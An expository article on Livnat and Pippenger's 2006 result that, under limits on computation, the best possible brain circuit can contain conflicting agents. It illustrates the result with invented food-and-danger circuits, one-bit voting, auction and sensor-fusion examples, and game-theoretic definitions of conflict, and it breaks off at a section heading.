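# Can limits on computation make the best possible brain a set of conflicting agents?

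## Why is it puzzling that one brain should contain conflicting agents?

In psychology, internal conflict is a pull towards incompatible courses of action at the same time. A dieter reaches for cake and then draws back, or a stray dog repeatedly approaches a stranger's sandwich and retreats. Psychologists have attributed a wide range of human and animal behaviour to such conflict, but it is less obvious why a brain should work this way. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed the question mathematically and concluded that conflict can be part of the best possible design for a brain with a single purpose, provided that the brain can do only a limited amount of computation.

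Adi Livnat, a biologist then at Princeton, described the puzzle in a seminar talk, *Internal Conflict in a Computational System*, a few weeks before the paper appeared. Livnat (2006) called internal conflict counterintuitive from a biological standpoint because it looks maladaptive compared with a seamless decision process that could have evolved instead.

In the simplest picture, natural selection acts on whole animals. The circuits behind a mouse's hunger and its fear succeed or fail together, depending on whether the mouse survives and breeds. (Selection can favor different outcomes for different genes within one animal, but conflict in the brain is puzzling even when it doesn't.) Suppose two mice behave identically. In the first, two parts of the brain struggle until one prevails, while in the second a single process goes straight to the same response. The second mouse saves whatever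 time and energy the struggle takes, so its descendants should replace the first mouse's. If the struggle sometimes produces the wrong response, they should do so faster.

Conflict within a herd or flock is easier to explain, because selection also acts on individual members and can favor one at another's expense. Within a brain, selection seems able to favor only the whole animal. Livnat and Pippenger concluded that conflict can emerge within a collective even when selection acts only on the collective.

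The argument for the seamless brain assumes that the second mouse was possible. Perhaps no brain with the same size and resources could produce the same behaviour smoothly. To find out, we need a way to describe behaviour without assuming anything about what goes on inside the head, and a way to work out which brains are possible with given resources.

### Behaviour as a function

Livnat and Pippenger described behaviour as a function that assigns one response to each state an animal can be in. A state includes the animal's own condition as well as its surroundings. Knight writes in *Brain circuit enables split-second decisions when cues conflict* that foraging animals must constantly weigh the chance of a meal against the risk that a predator will spot them. For a mouse at the mouth of its burrow, a minimal state consists of two yes/no facts, whether it is hungry and whether it smells a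 predator, and the possible responses are to forage or to hide.

A description of the mouse's situation has to include both the predator's scent and the mouse's hunger. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, reported unpublished experiments in which mice that smelled a predator put food first only when researchers artificially switched on a large number of their hunger neurons, and that number varied from mouse to mouse. The response to the same scent therefore changed with the animal's inner state.

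A function from states to responses doesn't specify how the brain produces each response. Two brains that work quite differently can compute the same function, even if only one of them contains a conflict. Visible hesitation is also weak evidence of conflict, because a single process may take a long time to compare two nearly equal options.

Two yes/no facts give four states, and a choice of two responses in each state gives 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. Ten yes/no facts give 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, which is more than 10³⁰⁸. One of these is best for the animal, or several tie. Whether a brain can compute the best one depends on its computational resources.

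### Circuits, gates and resource limits

A gate takes one or two yes/no signals and outputs one. An AND gate outputs "yes" when both inputs are "yes", an OR gate when at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A circuit is a network of gates in which some gates' outputs are other gates' inputs, and the last output is the response. Neurons are far more complicated than gates, but a circuit is like a brain in the way that matters here, because both have a limited number of elements that each do little.

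If circuits can be any size, every function of a finite list of yes/no facts has a circuit that computes it. But suppose a circuit takes ten facts as input and has at most twenty gates, each with two inputs. There are fewer than 10⁸⁴ ways to choose and wire the gates, but more than 10³⁰⁸ functions of ten facts. Almost every possible way of behaving therefore needs a larger circuit, and the best one may too.

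A resource limit is a cap or penalty on this sort of computation. It can be measured by the number of gates, or by time, memory, wiring, communication or energy. *An Approach to Bounded Rationality* treats such limits as penalties to subtract from the payoff. Its examples include the gates in a circuit and the states of a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of internal conditions.

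The mouse example illustrates the effect of a limit on computation. In this example, hiding is worth 0 in every state, foraging is worth the amounts below, the four states are equally common, and the only available gates are AND, OR and NOT. The values are invented.

| State | Value of foraging | Best circuit with no gates | Best with one gate | Best with two gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, no scent | +4 | forage | forage | forage |
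| Hungry, scent | −2 | forage | hide | hide |
| Sated, no scent | −1 | hide | forage | hide |
| Sated, scent | −5 | hide | hide | hide |
| Average value | | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

With two gates (a NOT on the scent signal, then an AND with the hunger signal), the mouse forages exactly when it should. With one gate, it does best by ignoring hunger and foraging whenever there is no scent. With no gates, its response must be fixed or copy an input, and it does best by foraging whenever it is hungry. The best one-gate mouse therefore attends only to danger and the best gateless mouse only to food, although the same quantity measures the success of both.

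A cap on the number of gates and a penalty for each gate can favour different designs. If the number is unlimited but each gate reduces value by more than 0.25, the gateless mouse does best. If the penalty is smaller, the two-gate mouse does best. The one-gate mouse wins under a cap of one, but is never the sole best design under a penalty. None of these mice contains any conflict. In a case this small, a limit only causes the mice with fewer gates to make predictable mistakes.

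### The best program a machine can run

Computer scientists call picking the best design within a limit "bounded optimality." The simple argument for it is that a decision can come too late to matter. Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, published the example of a person who needs to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car. Working out the right answer is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds.

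A precise definition comes from Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, who were writing about the foundations of artificial intelligence. They start with a function *f* that maps everything a system has perceived so far to an action. In an environment *E*, the function produces a history of events, and a utility function *U* gives that history a number. The value of *f* in *E*, written *V(f, E)*, is that number. For a class of environments **E**, in which each environment has a probability, *V(f, **E**)* is the probability-weighted average. The perfectly rational system then has the function

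$$f_{\mathrm{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E}),$$

where "argmax" means "whichever one gives the largest value". The search covers all functions, with no regard to whether any machine could compute them in time. Russell and Subramanian replaced it with a search over the set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of programs that a particular machine *M* can run:

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

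The value of a program *l* is the value of the behaviour it produces on machine *M*, including any delays. Russell and Subramanian give the example of tournament chess. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and it would lose on the clock. A personal computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters. That program is bounded-optimal for the machine, though Russell and Subramanian did not know which program it was.

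In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a rational chooser should maximise expected utility after allowing for the effort of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian took this to require the best deliberation on each occasion, and objected that finding it may take more work than the original decision. A bounded-optimal program is instead a single design for every situation the machine will meet. It can do worse than some rival in many of them, so long as its average is highest. A brain is in much the same position, because selection shapes one brain for a lifetime of situations. Livnat and Pippenger's problem replaces the program with a circuit, and the machine with a limit on the circuit's complexity.

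The utility function in the definition is external to the system, which may or may not contain any representation of it. It serves as the system objective, the single quantity that measures the performance of the whole decision system. For an animal, that quantity is fitness, roughly its success in leaving descendants, and no neuron has to encode it. The definition also doesn't restrict how the winning program works inside, so the program need not be harmonious. Russell and Subramanian agreed with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating".

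The case for a seamless brain is therefore weaker than it first seemed. With unlimited computation, a smooth process can always compute the best function, so conflict can add nothing. With limited computation, that process may need more computation than the brain has, and the best design that remains could in principle take any form. Whether that design could be a set of conflicting agents depends on what counts as conflict.

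### Agents, private objectives and equilibrium

A component is a part of a decision system with its own inputs and output. It is an agent if we can describe its behaviour as pursuing an objective. Suppose a component in the mouse's brain pushes for foraging whenever foraging would bring in food, across many states. We can then predict its output by treating it as an agent that maximises food. Russell and Subramanian use "agent" more broadly, for any physical entity viewed in terms of its perceptions and actions, so they would call the whole mouse the agent.

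Neither usage implies awareness or will. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* applies game theory, the mathematics of interacting choices, to brain regions. It notes that the theory is well established in fields where the players lack agency in the ordinary sense.

A private objective is a component's objective that differs from the system objective. Food intake, for example, usually rises and falls with the mouse's fitness, but a component that maximised it would send a hungry mouse out past a waiting cat.

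Two components conflict when their objectives rank the same outcomes in opposite orders. For example, a component that seeks food ranks "fed and exposed" above "hungry and safe", while one that minimises danger ranks them the other way round.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent can better meet its own objective by changing only its own choice. Suppose the food component and the safety component can each either push or rest. If only one pushes, that component gets its best outcome and the other gets its worst. If both push or both rest, the mouse dithers at the burrow entrance, which each component ranks between those two outcomes. Both pushing is then the only equilibrium, because each component does better by pushing, whatever the other does.

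This game reproduces the evolutionary puzzle. The mouse dithers both when its two components push and when they both rest, so if pushing uses any energy, the mouse would be better off with both at rest. But that arrangement is unstable, because either component gains by starting to push. A designer who could remove the components' private objectives would do so, and natural selection seems to be in the same position.

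An equilibrium does not by itself show conflict. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road and both keep left are in equilibrium, and they want the same thing. The origin of the objectives also matters. In the work on communication between brain regions, the modellers assumed that each region maximises its influence over the others, so they built in the differing objectives. In a talk, Livnat promised something harder: a game-theoretic definition of conflict and a method for inferring it in a circuit designed for one purpose.

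### Having parts, having different objectives, having conflict

Few people dispute that a brain has parts, but those parts need not be conflicting agents. Engineers and biologists call a system modular when it divides into densely connected parts with few connections between them, which describes only its wiring. Russell and Subramanian's main example is an automated mail sorter whose program is a sequence of separate decision procedures. Each procedure looks at the same envelope and recommends a bin, and when time runs out the machine follows the recommendation of the best procedure to have finished. The procedures differ only in speed and quality, and all are judged by whether they sort accurately without jams, so when they recommend different bins for the same letter, the disagreement comes from error.

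It takes more evidence to show that the parts have different objectives. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, a study of simulated learners, provides a clear case, because each artificial agent was built from subagents that each served a separate need. Subagents with different objectives can still prefer the same option. A subagent for food and a subagent for water would both rank eating a melon above leaving it. But if the food were at one end of a dry valley and the water at the other, they would rank the two walks in opposite orders. Conflict therefore depends on which outcomes are at stake as well as on the objectives, so a list of a brain's drives does not show how often they clash.

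Opposed outputs can also come from components that share an aim. Imagine two lookouts on opposite sides of a camp who both want everyone in it to survive. One shouts "run left" and the other "run right" because each has seen a different wolf. Both give the best advice they can from where they stand. A common-interest reading describes a system in this way, with every component pursuing the system objective using what it can see and compute. This reading is clearly right for the lookouts, because they would agree if each could see what the other sees and had time to think. But the food and safety components in the mouse would keep opposing each other however much they knew.

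## How can a limit on computation favour parts that disagree?

The small example below shows how two parts can come to disagree in a design chosen only for the whole system's performance. The example is invented and is not the circuit that Livnat and Pippenger analysed.

An animal finds food near a danger. The amount of food, *f*, and the degree of danger, *d*, can each be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and all 16 combinations are equally likely. The system objective is *f* − *d* if the animal approaches and 0 if it retreats.

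| Payoff from approaching | *d* = 0 | *d* = 1 | *d* = 2 | *d* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| *f* = 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| *f* = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| *f* = 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, faces the same sort of choice. *Satiety behavior is regulated by ASI/ASH reciprocal antagonism* traces the circuit the worm uses to combine attractive and repellent cues about food. Unlike the mouse example, this one leaves out hunger.

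With unlimited computation, the animal approaches whenever food exceeds danger. It does so in six of the 16 states, with gains of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. These add up to 10, so the average over all 16 states is 10/16, which is the highest any design can achieve.

### What each part can report

Now suppose that one part of the brain senses only the food and another senses only the danger. Each sends a short message to a combiner, which makes the animal approach or retreat. The parts send their messages at the same time, so neither can respond to the other. The resource limit is the number of bits (yes/no signals) they can send.

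If only one bit can reach the combiner, only one part can report. The food part does best by sending "yes" when *f* is 2 or 3. Approaching then yields a total of 2 across the four states with *f* = 2, and 6 across the four with *f* = 3, so the average is 8/16. The danger part does equally well alone, by sending "yes" when *d* is 0 or 1.

If each part sends one bit, the combiner could follow the rule that the animal approaches only if both parts send "yes". The next table gives the total payoff over the 16 states for each pair of cut-offs.

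| Food part sends "yes" if | Danger part: *d* = 0 | *d* ≤ 1 | *d* ≤ 2 | any *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any *f* | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| *f* ≥ 1 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| *f* ≥ 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| *f* = 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The best total is 9, an average of 9/16. A design can reach it by approaching only if *f* is at least 2 and *d* is at most 2. The only mistake that lowers this design's total is retreating when there is one unit of food and no danger.

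No other cut-offs or combining rule can raise the total to 10. To earn 10, the animal would have to approach in every state where approaching gains something and retreat in every state where it loses something. The food part could not then send the same message for *f* = 0 and *f* = 2, because when *d* = 1 approaching loses 1 if *f* = 0 and gains 1 if *f* = 2. Similarly, it could not group 0 with 3, or 1 with 3. Its two messages would have to mean "0 or 1" and "2 or 3", and the same argument forces the same grouping on the danger part. But the combiner would then receive identical messages when *f* = 1 and *d* = 0, where approaching gains 1, and when *f* = 0 and *d* = 1, where it loses 1, so it would choose wrongly in one of these states. Since every total is a whole number, 9 is the best possible.

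The animal can earn the full 10/16 if the danger part sends a second bit and the combiner can use it freely. The danger part then reports its exact reading, while the food part still reports only whether *f* is at least 2. The animal approaches if *d* = 0, retreats if *d* = 3, and follows the food part if *d* is 1 or 2. The extra bit would not help if approaching still required a plain "yes" from each part.

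| Messages available | Best average payoff | A design that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| One bit in total | 8/16 | approach if *f* ≥ 2 |
| One bit from each part | 9/16 | approach if *f* ≥ 2 and *d* ≤ 2 |
| Two bits from one part, one from the other | 10/16 | approach if *d* = 0, or if *d* is 1 or 2 and *f* ≥ 2 |
| No limit | 10/16 | approach if *f* > *d* |

The timing of the bits matters as well as their number. If the food part sends its bit first and the danger part receives it, the danger part can use a cut-off of 2 when food is plentiful and 0 when it is scarce, and the combiner can follow the danger part. This also earns 10/16 with only one bit from each part, but it needs an extra connection between the parts and time for the danger part to respond.

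### The two parts as agents

In the design that approaches only if *f* ≥ 2 and *d* ≤ 2, each part's bit is its vote. The food part's vote matters only when the danger part votes "yes", because otherwise the animal retreats anyway. When the danger part votes "yes", *d* is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, so its average is 1 and approaching is worth *f* − 1 on average.

That value is negative when *f* = 0, zero when *f* = 1, and positive when *f* is 2 or 3. The food part's votes fit an agent that gains *f* − 1 from approaching and nothing from retreating. When *f* = 1, such an agent is indifferent, and in this design the food part votes "no".

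The danger part's vote matters only when *f* is 2 or 3. These average 2.5, so the danger part behaves as if approaching were worth 2.5 − *d*. This is positive up to *d* = 2 and negative at *d* = 3, which is where its vote changes.

Neither formula is the system objective, so both are private objectives. They also conflict. If *f* and *d* are both 3, approaching is worth 2 to the food part and −0.5 to the danger part, while retreating is worth 0 to both.

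| Food part | Danger part | Number of states | Response | Total payoff if the animal approached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 6 | approach | 9 |
| yes | no | 2 | retreat | −1 |
| no | yes | 6 | retreat | −3 |
| no | no | 2 | retreat | −5 |

The parts vote differently in 8 of the 16 states. In three of these, *f* = 1 and the food part is indifferent, so the private objectives are strictly opposed in the other five. The votes are also a Nash equilibrium under the private objectives.

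The constants 1 and 2.5 are specific to the pair, because each is an average over the states in which the other part votes "yes". If the danger part worked alone, its best vote at *d* = 2 would be "no", because the average amount of food is only 1.5. In the pair, it votes "yes" at *d* = 2 because the food part will block the approach if there is little food.

Engineers have studied this kind of problem in sensor networks. *Decentralized Detection* reviews the theory of sensors that each send a short message to a "fusion center", which makes one decision. Its author, Tsitsiklis, warns that the best messages for the system may be very poor decisions if judged separately, so a message cannot in general be read as the sensor's own tentative decision. The danger part's "yes" at *d* = 2 is such a message. It is bad advice about the average situation, but a useful signal to a combiner that also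 receives the food part's message.

In the best design, no sensor can improve the common result by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. Tsitsiklis calls this "person-by-person" optimality, and points out that it is necessary but may not be enough. If both parts in the food-and-danger example always vote "no", neither can change the response alone. The arrangement is stable, but the animal never approaches and earns 0. A process that adjusts one part at a time could get stuck there.

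### The same problem on a continuous scale

The example uses whole numbers only for convenience. *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication* (Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal, 2011) solves an equivalent problem in which the two quantities can take any value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Two bidders, Alice and Bob, each know what an item is worth to them, but each can send the auctioneer only one bit. The auctioneer aims to give the item to whoever values it more. If Alice's value stands for the food and Bob's for the danger, giving the item to Alice corresponds to approaching.

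In the best design, Alice bids high if her value is above 1/3 and Bob bids high if his is above 2/3. Alice gets the item only if she bids high and Bob bids low. As with the constants 1 and 2.5, each cut-off is an average of the other side's values. Call Alice's cut-off *x* and Bob's *y*. When Bob bids low, his value averages *y*/2, so Alice should get the item if hers is higher than that. When Alice bids high, her value averages (1 + *x*)/2, and Bob should get the item if his is higher. The two conditions are

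$$x = \frac{y}{2}, \qquad y = \frac{1+x}{2},$$

and their only solution is *x* = 1/3, *y* = 2/3. Blumrosen and colleagues call such cut-offs "mutually centered".

The winner's value averages 0.648 under this design, against 0.667 with unlimited messages. In the food-and-danger version, where retreating is worth 0, the averages are 0.148 and 0.167, so the one-bit design achieves eight ninths of the maximum. With *k* possible messages per bidder, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*k*², but on a continuous scale no finite number of messages removes it entirely. Blumrosen and colleagues also found that bidders can do better by sending messages in turn, as in the version where the danger part receives the food part's message first.

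The cut-offs were chosen to serve the total, but purely selfish bidders would also use them if they faced the right prices. Alice pays 1/3 if she wins, so her gain from winning is her value minus 1/3, and she does best to bid high exactly when the best design requires it. Bob's price is 2/3 when both bid high, which makes his cut-off the selfish choice too. These prices play the same role as the constants in the private objectives. A system of selfish parts can therefore perform as well as one whose parts serve the whole, if something sets the constants correctly.

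### Identical parts can need different rules

Two sensors can do best with different rules even when they are identical, unlike the food and danger parts, which sense different things. *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors* (Sanjari, Saldi and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The world is in one of two equally likely conditions, H₁ or H₂, and each sensor gets an independent reading of 1, 2 or 3. These readings have probabilities 4/5, 1/5 and 0 under H₁, and 1/3 each under H₂. Each sensor can send one bit, and the aim is to identify the condition with as few errors as possible.

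A strict sensor reports H₁ only for a reading of 1, while a lenient one reports it for 1 or 2. With one of each, the best combiner chooses H₁ only when both sensors report it. This design errs with probability ½(1/5 + 2/9) = 19/90, about 21.1%. Two lenient sensors err with probability 2/9, about 22.2%, and two strict ones with probability 53/225, about 23.6%. So in the best design, two sensors that both read 2 send opposite reports, even though they are built alike, have equally good evidence and serve the same aim.

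The gain over the best identical pair is only about one percentage point in this example. Sanjari and colleagues also proved, under some technical conditions, that the advantage disappears as the number of sensors grows without limit, if performance is measured by how fast the error rate falls with each added sensor. Different rules help when there are few messages, because two different cut-offs divide the possible situations more finely than one cut-off used twice.

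Tsitsiklis describes another case, from Tenney and Sandell, in which the penalty for errors gives a direct reason to disagree. Two sensors each report which of two conditions holds. One wrong report carries a penalty of 1, but two wrong reports carry a very large penalty. The sensors' reports should therefore usually differ, so that at least one is right.

### From different votes to different goals

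The food-and-danger example shows that a resource limit can make a divided design the best available. When each part can send only one bit, two parts that vote differently half the time earn more than any design that relies on either alone. If the combiner could receive both readings in full, it could compare them directly, and the separate votes would serve no purpose.

However, the example began with two separate senses and narrow channels from them, so the limit did not create the division by itself. A single part that sensed both food and danger could compare them and send the right answer in one bit. The example cannot show whether a limit on computation can also favour division when every part has access to all the information, which is a harder question.

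As with the mail sorter, separate roles do not require separate goals. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) develops a general method for finding the best arrangement of limited units, such as employees, neurons or processors. Each unit specialises in one part of the overall decision, depending on its limits.

Even the disagreement between the votes is weak evidence of opposed goals. Food and danger vary independently in the example, so any two parts whose votes depend on what they sense must sometimes disagree. The votes also don't determine the parts' private objectives. The food part would vote the same way whether its reward for approaching were *f* − 1.5 or ten times that. Another design in the table, which approaches if *f* ≥ 1 and *d* ≤ 1, also earns 9/16, but the same calculation gives its parts the objectives *f* − 0.5 and 2 − *d*. The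 votes would also be the same if both parts were trying to maximise *f* − *d* and each used an average in place of the reading it cannot see.

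## What did Livnat and Pippenger show?

Livnat and Pippenger found that, under what they called "natural physiological limitations", a system well designed for one purpose can contain conflict. Their finding is a counterexample to the argument for a seamless brain, which implies that such a system should never contain conflict.

Livnat stated the claim more technically in the abstract of his seminar talk. The systems are circuits of a restricted kind, their computational complexity is limited, and the best circuit within that limit "can be composed of" conflicting agents.

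Livnat and Pippenger claim that in at least one case the best circuit consists of conflicting agents. One case is enough to show that limits on computation can produce conflict in the best circuit, but not that every limit does, or that most do. It also doesn't show that conflict is useful in itself, because a circuit can be the best available for what it computes, with conflict as a by-product.

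The claim would explain less if a harmonious circuit did equally well within the same limit, because selection could then allow the conflicting circuit to persist but would not favour it. Livnat's abstract refers to "the" boundedly optimal circuit, which suggests that only one circuit is optimal, while the paper's abstract refers only to "an" optimal system that can involve conflict.

A proof of such a claim has to present a circuit, show that no other circuit within the cap does better, and show that the circuit's parts meet a definition of conflict. The two abstracts give the result but not the gates, the payoffs, the winning circuit or the definition. The example below is therefore invented. It has the same logical form, but its details are not Livnat and Pippenger's.

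### A circuit that divides itself

The earlier food-and-danger example began with one part that sensed only food and another that sensed only danger. Suppose instead that every part of the brain receives both readings but is limited in what it can compute. The payoff is still *f* − *d* for approaching and 0 for retreating, with *f* and *d* each equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

The brain can use two kinds of element. A comparator outputs "yes" if a reading is at least a fixed number (or, in another version, if it is below that number). A gate combines two outputs using AND or OR. The last element's output is the brain's response. The brain's complexity is its total number of elements.

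| Elements allowed | Best average payoff | A circuit that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | always retreat |
| 1 or 2 | 8/16 | approach if *f* ≥ 2 |
| 3 or 4 | 9/16 | approach if *f* ≥ 2 and *d* ≤ 2 |
| 5 or more | 10/16 | approach if *d* = 0, or if *d* ≤ 2 and *f* ≥ 2 |

With three elements, the only useful arrangement is two comparators and a gate. If both comparators test food, the response depends on food alone, and the best possible average is 8/16. The same is true if both test danger. If one tests food and the other tests danger, the gate receives one bit about each, so the maximum is 9/16 by the earlier argument about one-bit messages. A fourth element doesn't help, because using a third comparator requires a second gate, which makes five elements.

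There are 12 comparators that sometimes say "yes" and sometimes "no": three cut-offs in two directions for each reading. They form 66 pairs, so with two kinds of gate there are 132 circuits to consider. Exactly six of them earn 9/16:

- Three use AND. They approach if *f* ≥ 1 and *d* ≤ 1, if *f* ≥ 1 and *d* ≤ 2, or if *f* ≥ 2 and *d* ≤ 2.
- Three use OR. They approach if *f* ≥ 2 or *d* = 0, if *f* = 3 or *d* = 0, or if *f* = 3 or *d* ≤ 1.

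All six winning circuits have one comparator for food and one for danger. The search was free to use two food comparators or two danger comparators instead, but those circuits earned less. In this example, a limit on what each element can compute is enough to make specialists the best choice, and this holds for all six winners.

### From comparators to conflicting agents

Specialised parts of a circuit do not necessarily conflict. To show that they do, we have to choose which parts to treat as agents, attribute an objective to each, and compare the objectives.

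Whether the circuit contains conflicting agents depends on which parts count as agents. If the whole circuit counts as a single agent, it has no agents inside it to conflict. If the two comparators count as agents, the gate is the rule that turns their votes into a response. The paper's title describes the brain as "composed of" conflicting agents, but in its abstract the system can "involve" them, which leaves room for parts that are not agents, such as this gate.

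For the circuit that approaches if *f* ≥ 2 and *d* ≤ 2, the earlier calculation gives the food comparator the objective *f* − 1 and the danger comparator the objective 2.5 − *d*. That calculation used the states where a part's vote makes a difference. The next table totals these private objectives and the animal's own payoff over the 16 states, and shows what would happen if one comparator stopped vetoing approaches.

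| Arrangement | Food comparator's total | Danger comparator's total | Animal's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their cut-offs | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Danger comparator always votes "yes" | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Food comparator always votes "yes" | 6 | 18 | 6 |

Each comparator would do better by its own objective if the other gave way, but worse if it gave way itself. The animal would do worse if either comparator won outright.

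Whether this counts as conflict depends on the definition. Rossi (2009) later defined conflict for games in general, in *Measuring Conflict and Power in Strategic Settings*. A game has common interest if some combination of actions gives every player its highest possible payoff. Otherwise there is conflict, because whatever the players do, at least one of them would get a higher payoff from a different combination.

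The two comparators meet this test. Across all possible voting rules, the food comparator's total can reach its maximum of 12 only if the animal approaches whenever *f* is 2 or 3. The danger comparator's total can reach its maximum of 18 only if the animal retreats whenever *d* = 3. The animal can't do both when both readings are 3, so no pair of rules gives both comparators their maximum. The other five winning circuits contain the same conflict. When objectives are attributed by the same method, approaching at *f* = *d* = 3 is a gain for the food comparator and a loss for the danger comparator in each circuit, although the animal does equally well either way.

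Rossi's definition of conflict is stricter than one that counts any pair of outcomes ranked in opposite orders. Suppose a mouse could be fed and safe at once, and its food and safety components both ranked that outcome first. Rossi would call this a game of common interest, even if the components disagreed about whether "fed and exposed" was better than "hungry and safe". Rossi also proposes an index of conflict that runs from 0, for games of common interest, to 1, for games of "full conflict". A yes-or-no definition is enough to show that conflict can exist in an optimal brain, but a claim about how much conflict it contains would need such an index.

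The conclusion that the circuit's parts conflict depends largely on how objectives are attributed to them. Livnat and Pippenger searched for the best circuit using only the animal's payoff, and afterwards inferred the private objectives by interpreting the comparators' votes. A reader could therefore accept that a circuit is optimal but reject the description of its parts as agents with opposed goals.

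### What the result depends on

The conclusion holds within what Livnat called a "restricted circuit model", but it can fail if other kinds of element are allowed. Suppose we add an element to the example that compares the two readings and outputs "yes" when *f* is greater than *d*. A single element of this kind achieves the full 10/16, so the two specialists are no longer the best design under any cap that allows at least one element. A neuron excited by food signals and inhibited by danger signals can make roughly this comparison, so the invented circuit is not evidence that a real brain would need to divide this particular decision.

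A different restriction might produce conflict in a different task, or in none. Applying such a theorem to an animal would require showing that the permitted elements resemble neurons in what they can do. Showing that the animal's brain has limits would not be enough, because every brain has them.

The size of the cap also matters, but raising it doesn't always remove the division. With one or two elements, the best circuit relies on a single comparator, and nothing in the circuit opposes it. With three, the two specialists appear. With five, the animal makes no harmful mistakes, but its circuit still combines separate assessments of food and danger because no element can compare the two readings directly. A better kind of element, one that can make that comparison, removes the need for specialists.

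Like the one-gate mouse, the three-element circuit is best when the number of elements is capped, but it is never the only best circuit when each element carries a fixed penalty. Going from one element to three raises the average payoff by 1/16, and so does going from three to five, so if the first increase is worth the penalty, the second is too.

The result also depends on an assumption about the range of situations. If the danger were always 1, approaching would be worth *f* − 1, and a single comparator that output "yes" at *f* ≥ 2 would get the maximum payoff. A second agent would then add nothing, even with the same elements and the same cap. Specialists are worth having only if both readings vary and both affect the payoff.

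Finally, the system has a single purpose. This assumption rules out the unsurprising explanation that the parts conflict because a designer gave them different goals or because they have separate interests. It doesn't help to produce the conflict.

### Conflict without competition between the parts

Livnat and Pippenger's conclusion about collectives follows from their result about optimal design. Selection on whole collectives favours whichever feasible design performs best as a whole, even if that design contains conflicting agents. The agents need not reproduce separately or compete to leave descendants for this to happen.

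The three-element circuits show how this could happen. Suppose animals reproduce as wholes, none can have more than three elements, and each lineage multiplies by 1 plus its average payoff in every generation. A lineage with the best divided circuit then grows by a factor of 1.5625 per generation, and one that relies on a single comparator grows by a factor of at most 1.5. If the two start equally common, the divided lineage is ten times as common after 57 generations. A comparator leaves no descendants of its own, and selection never favors it for meeting its private objective.

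Selection also preserves the conflict between the comparators. A mutation that removed either comparator's veto would benefit the other comparator but lower the animal's payoff, so the mutant lineage would decline.

Livnat and Pippenger's result means that conflict within a group isn't enough to show that selection has favoured some members at the others' expense. A limit on how the group processes information could also make its members work against one another. To tell the two explanations apart, a biologist would need other evidence, such as whether the members reproduce separately and whether the group would do better if one side gave way.

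The result is about the best possible design, which evolution may not find. In the example, an animal with one comparator gains nothing from a second until a gate connects the two. If each new element required a separate mutation, the first would bring no advantage and could be lost before the next appeared. The lineage might then keep its single comparator indefinitely, even though a better, divided circuit is possible within the same limit.

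## Do the parts really have opposed goals?

The two comparators in the three-element circuit conflict if the food comparator's objective is *f* − 1 and the danger comparator's is 2.5 − *d*. But their votes also fit a common-interest reading, in which both have the animal's payoff, *f* − *d*, as their objective. In any design that is the best available by the system objective, the parts' behavior is likewise consistent with all of them sharing that objective.

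### Why a common-interest reading is always available

Suppose a design has *n* components. Component *i* follows a rule γᵢ, which fixes its output for every input. Let *J* be the system objective, averaged over all the situations the system meets, and let γ* be the best design within the resource limit. Now replace one component's rule with any other rule that keeps the design within the limit, and leave the other components alone. The result is one of the designs that γ* had to beat or equal, so

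$$J(\gamma_1^*, \ldots, \gamma_i, \ldots, \gamma_n^*) \le J(\gamma_1^*, \ldots, \gamma_i^*, \ldots, \gamma_n^*).$$

If every component's objective is *J*, no component can do better by changing its own rule alone, so the design is a Nash equilibrium.

The argument covers only replacements that keep the circuit within its limit. Doubling a component's size might improve the whole, but if that put the circuit over the limit, the larger circuit would not be an available design under either reading.

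In the food-and-danger design, each part has 16 possible rules, because it can send "yes" or "no" for each of four readings. If the danger part votes "yes" for *d* ≤ 2, a "yes" from the food part adds −3, 0, 3 or 6 to the animal's total as *f* goes from 0 to 3. The food part's best total is therefore 9, which it gets by voting "yes" at 2 and 3. If the food part keeps to that rule, a "yes" from the danger part adds 5, 3, 1 or −1 as *d* goes from 0 to 3, so its best total is also 9. If both parts shared the goal of maximizing the animal's total, neither would have a reason to change its rule. When both readings are 3, each would value approaching and retreating equally, at 0, so they would have no conflict.

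Shared goals also matter in the study of juries and elections. A Condorcet jury theorem states that when voters want the same outcome but have different information, the group's choice is better on average than any one member's. Simple versions assume that each voter votes honestly. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, showed that any such theorem also has a version for strategic voters. The voting strategies that serve the group best are an equilibrium, and they do at least as well as honest voting.

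Strategic voting is therefore poor evidence of a private agenda. If the food and danger parts each voted as they would when working alone, the animal would approach when *f* ≥ 2 and *d* ≤ 1, for a total of 8. The total would rise to 9 if either the food part also accepted *f* = 1 or the danger part also accepted *d* = 2. So honest voting isn't an equilibrium here, even if both parts want exactly what the animal needs.

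### The economics of teams

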